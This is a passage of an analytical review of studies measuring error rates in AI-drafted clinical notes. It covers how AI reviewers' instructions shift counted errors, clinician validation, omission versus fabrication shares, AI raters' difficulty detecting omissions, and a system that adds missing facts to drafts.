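With the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 accepted 902 candidates that it had previously rejected, and it didn't reject any that it had previously accepted. Because all 902 changes were in the same direction, a McNemar test is hardly necessary.

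The error rate also varied by model, with GPT-5.5 finding errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. The full panel's results were close to Claude Opus 5's alone, so the headline figure of 31.3% largely reflects Claude Opus 5's assessments.

The strict and lenient instructions differ in at least two ways, how sure the reviewer has to be and what counts as an error, and the experiment can't separate their effects. For text under the wrong heading, acceptance rose from about 4% under the strict instruction to 88.5% under the lenient one, probably because only the lenient one counts lapses in documentation practice as errors. A third instruction that kept the strict definition of an error but didn't tell the reviewer to reject by default would show how much each change contributed.

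A vendor's research team found a similar effect when it changed only the definition of a hallucination. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), an AI rater that did not allow for clinical inference reported a hallucination rate of 35.2% across 100 transcripts, compared with 10.4% for human annotators. It flagged reasonable diagnoses, such as a peptic ulcer, because nobody had said them aloud. When the team told the rater to accept such inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, according to Fox and colleagues. The team considers the second definition correct. That is sensible for an Assessment section but riskier for a history, where "denies leg swelling" might pass as a reasonable inference.

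### Clinicians who accepted almost everything

Neither the strict nor the lenient error rate is the true one, and the audit's clinician checks don't show which is closer. A physician co-author judged 21 randomly chosen findings mixed with nine important candidates that the panel had rejected, without knowing which were which. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 findings (95%, interval 77% to 99%). A clinician with no other role in the study judged a different set of 12 findings mixed with four rejected candidates, and upheld all 12 findings (100%, interval 76% to 100%).

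Both clinicians also judged every rejected candidate to be a real error. In one case, the treating clinician had explained the warning signs of meningitis, and the note recorded one of them, a rash that doesn't fade under pressure, as an observed finding. The patient's rash did fade. Both AI reviewers had rejected this candidate, although the note had invented an alarming pertinent positive.

If the clinicians were right, the strict panel rejected many real errors. It rejected 1,697 candidates that it had rated highly important. The physician upheld nine out of nine, which gives a 95% interval with a lower end of about 70%. Even at 70%, nearly 1,200 of the rejected candidates would be real errors, about twice the 618 that the panel accepted.

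But the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with any claimed error that came with supporting quotations, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge. None of the items was a claim the researchers knew to be false, such as a complaint that a note omits an allergy it lists. Including a few such claims in each set would have shown whether the clinicians were checking them.

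### Products with no patient record

The scribes had no patient record to consult, which probably raised the error rate. Ninety-three findings concern an invented name or sex. In one consultation the patient's name was inaudible, and scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Another 44 findings concern calendar dates that a scribe worked out from words such as "yesterday".

Without these two groups of errors, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The lower figure isn't an estimate for scribes connected to the patient's record either, because they would avoid many of these errors and might avoid some others. Scribe B also replaces scribe C as the product with the highest rate, since B's rate falls from 40.4% to 31.9% and C's from 42.3% to 30.3%. Scribe A had the lowest rate in both cases, but it worked from transcripts and couldn't mishear anything, so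 the audit is a poor basis for ranking the three.

Other limitations affect the count in ways that are harder to estimate. Nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter removed, and the count excludes any errors missed in all twelve readings. The researchers ran the panel only once, although its answers would vary somewhat from run to run. They also had no clinician-written notes on the same consultations for comparison.

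Fox and his co-authors build evaluation tools commercially, so they have an interest in showing that error rates need careful measurement. They released their prompts and all 618 findings, which lets others check much of the work, but withheld the notes because of the products' terms of use.

### Do instructions explain the published omission shares?

Omissions made up 23% of errors in this audit, compared with between 54% and 86% in the error-counting studies that used scripted visits. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in reviewing alone could produce a spread as large as the one among the published studies.

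Part of their case is convincing. The strict panel accepted 24.6% of the candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A reviewer can look up whether anyone mentioned a drug, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The panel also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under an unexpected heading. When the researchers had an AI model examine 40 rejected omissions, this rule accounted for ten of the rejections. Reviewers with a list of required facts would probably have accepted many more omissions.

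The experiment doesn't show that reviewing standards caused the published spread, though. Omissions ranged from 22% to 34% of accepted errors across its four conditions, a gap of 12 percentage points, compared with 32 points among the published figures. The paper describes both as roughly 1.5-fold differences, but that comparison is misleading because a share can't exceed 100%. The ratio of omissions to all other errors is more informative. In the experiment, it ranged from 29 to 51 omissions per 100 other errors, a factor of 1.8. In the published studies, it ranged from about 118 to 630, a factor of more than five.

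If the panel had accepted omissions as readily as fabrications, omissions would have made up about 44% of its findings, which is still below the lowest published share. The remaining difference would have to come from the products, the visits, or what the reviewers were looking for.

The choice of product clearly matters. The two scribes in the MedStar study were reviewed in the same way, and the gap between them (83% and 54%) still covers most of the published range.

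The published studies also used human reviewers, while the experiment changed the instructions only for an AI model. A model told to reject a claim whenever it is uncertain may follow that instruction much more literally than a physician would. Researchers could test how much the instructions affect physicians by giving them all the same notes and randomly assigning each physician the strict or the lenient instructions.

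### Two percentages with different denominators

The way researchers count errors can change a comparison as much as the reviewing standard does. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes sentence by sentence. The notes came from 18 experiments on the same 25 acted British consultations, mostly with different prompts for GPT-4. Two clinicians checked each note, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. All the authors list Tortus AI as an affiliation, and the first prompts came from its product.

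The doctors found 191 hallucinations and 1,712 omissions, about nine times as many. The omission rate (3.45%) is only a little over twice the hallucination rate (1.47%) because omissions are counted as a share of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and hallucinations as a share of the 12,999 sentences in the notes. The ninefold ratio is also rough, because one omitted fact can take up two sentences of conversation, a question and its answer.

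The doctors classed 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions as major, meaning that they could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. There were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). Of the 191 hallucinations, 56 were "negations", which contradicted what someone had said. The researchers considered these the most worrying kind, because a reader without the recording may not be able to tell which version is true.

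One prompt asked GPT-4 to include all the important negatives that the clinician had elicited, along with the positive findings. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across the 25 notes, and minor ones from 114 to 74. The new prompt differed from the old one in several other ways, so the instruction about negatives may not explain the whole drop, but a vendor could try it with little effort.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts produced fewer errors than clinicians do, but they compared only the major errors in the AI-drafted notes with Moramarco and colleagues' count of all errors in doctors' notes. With minor omissions included, notes from the improved prompt averaged 3.4 omissions each, close to the doctors' average of about four. Different reviewers counted the omissions in the two studies and applied different standards, so even this comparison doesn't show which notes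 were more complete.

### AI raters and missing facts

Hospitals that want to check thousands of drafts will probably have to rely mostly on AI raters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the audit, tested how well these raters detect omissions.

The researchers first considered using the clinician-written notes in two public datasets as the reference standard. An AI check found at least one material discrepancy between each of the 98 notes and its transcript, averaging about seven per note in one dataset and 11 in the other. Those numbers also depend on the reviewer's instructions, but they are a reason for caution about using a clinician's note as the reference standard.

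They therefore built their own test from 495 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note was complete according to a list of facts from the transcript, and the other was the same note with one planted error. The error was an omission in 293 pairs and something added or changed in the other 202. An AI rater then scored both notes against the transcript, using eight versions of the rating task.

When the error was an addition or a change, the rater scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the version and counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. In practice, a rater sees only one note, which makes errors harder to detect. The most accurate version flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes.

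The researchers' explanation is that an added statement gives the rater something to look up, while the question "is anything missing?" doesn't. Results improved when the rater first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, which is how people use a consultation checklist. The researchers tested two methods of this type:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | Cost per note |
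|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking facts | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One long prompt that does both | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The first method identifies the missing fact, while the second gives only a score. Neither is good enough to clear a note. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, about the rate in the audit. The single prompt would flag 55 of them along with 53 complete notes, so about half its flags would be false alarms. It would miss the other 95 notes with omissions. More than 10% of the notes it passed would still have an omission, compared with 15% before checking.

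A completeness percentage would not have helped much in finding notes with omissions. With the first method, complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference was small because one missing fact among nearly 40 hardly changes the percentage. The method worked better when it flagged any note that lacked a critical fact.

Both methods almost always missed a fact's omission from one section when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the first method flagged none and the second flagged four. It is debatable whether these misses are failures. If a note leaves the father's heart attack out of the family history but mentions it in the Assessment, a careful reader will find it, but someone who checks only the family history won't.

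Ordinary AI raters did poorly partly because they ran on low-compute settings. Letting one version reason at length before answering raised its score on omissions from 57% to 67%. A Google model that gave a simple overall score flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 4% of complete ones. Newer models may well do better, but with either change, omissions remained much harder to detect than additions.

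The methods also performed differently on notes from the three commercial scribes. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of notes in which the audit had found an omission, but also flagged 44.2% of those in which it had found no error. After the researchers reset the threshold, these figures fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would therefore need people to check a sample of its own notes in order to set the threshold. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions, since the audit's strict panel had decided which notes were free of errors.

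People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. They caught a similar share of the planted factual errors, so unlike the AI raters, they were not much worse at catching omissions than factual errors.

### Putting missing facts back

In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a system that adds missing facts to draft notes, using 45 real rehabilitation sessions and 40 of the simulated American visits. The system extracts medical concepts from the transcript, identifies those missing from the draft, and prompts a language model to add each one that the transcript supports.

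Recall rose after revision for every model tested. For the rehabilitation sessions, GPT-5 Pro's drafts contained 43.4% of the statements in the therapist's own note before revision and 46.6% afterwards. Across all models and both sets of visits, the gain ranged from 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points, or about one extra statement from the therapist's note per session.

The revised notes were also much longer. In the rehabilitation sessions, the system added 4,703 statements across three of the models, or about 35 per note. An AI rater found support in the transcript for 75% of them. The other quarter, nearly nine per note, were either inventions or supported statements that the rater missed in a long transcript, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Therapists would have to read all 35 additions to gain roughly one statement they had thought worth writing down.

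Many of the facts that remained missing were not in the recording. Five AI models checked whether the transcript supported each of the 862 statements in the therapists' notes, and a majority found no support for 475 (55%). Therapists see how well a patient walks and how much help the patient needs to stand up, but often don't say so aloud. A draft that left out all these observations could still get full marks from a rater who had only the transcript.
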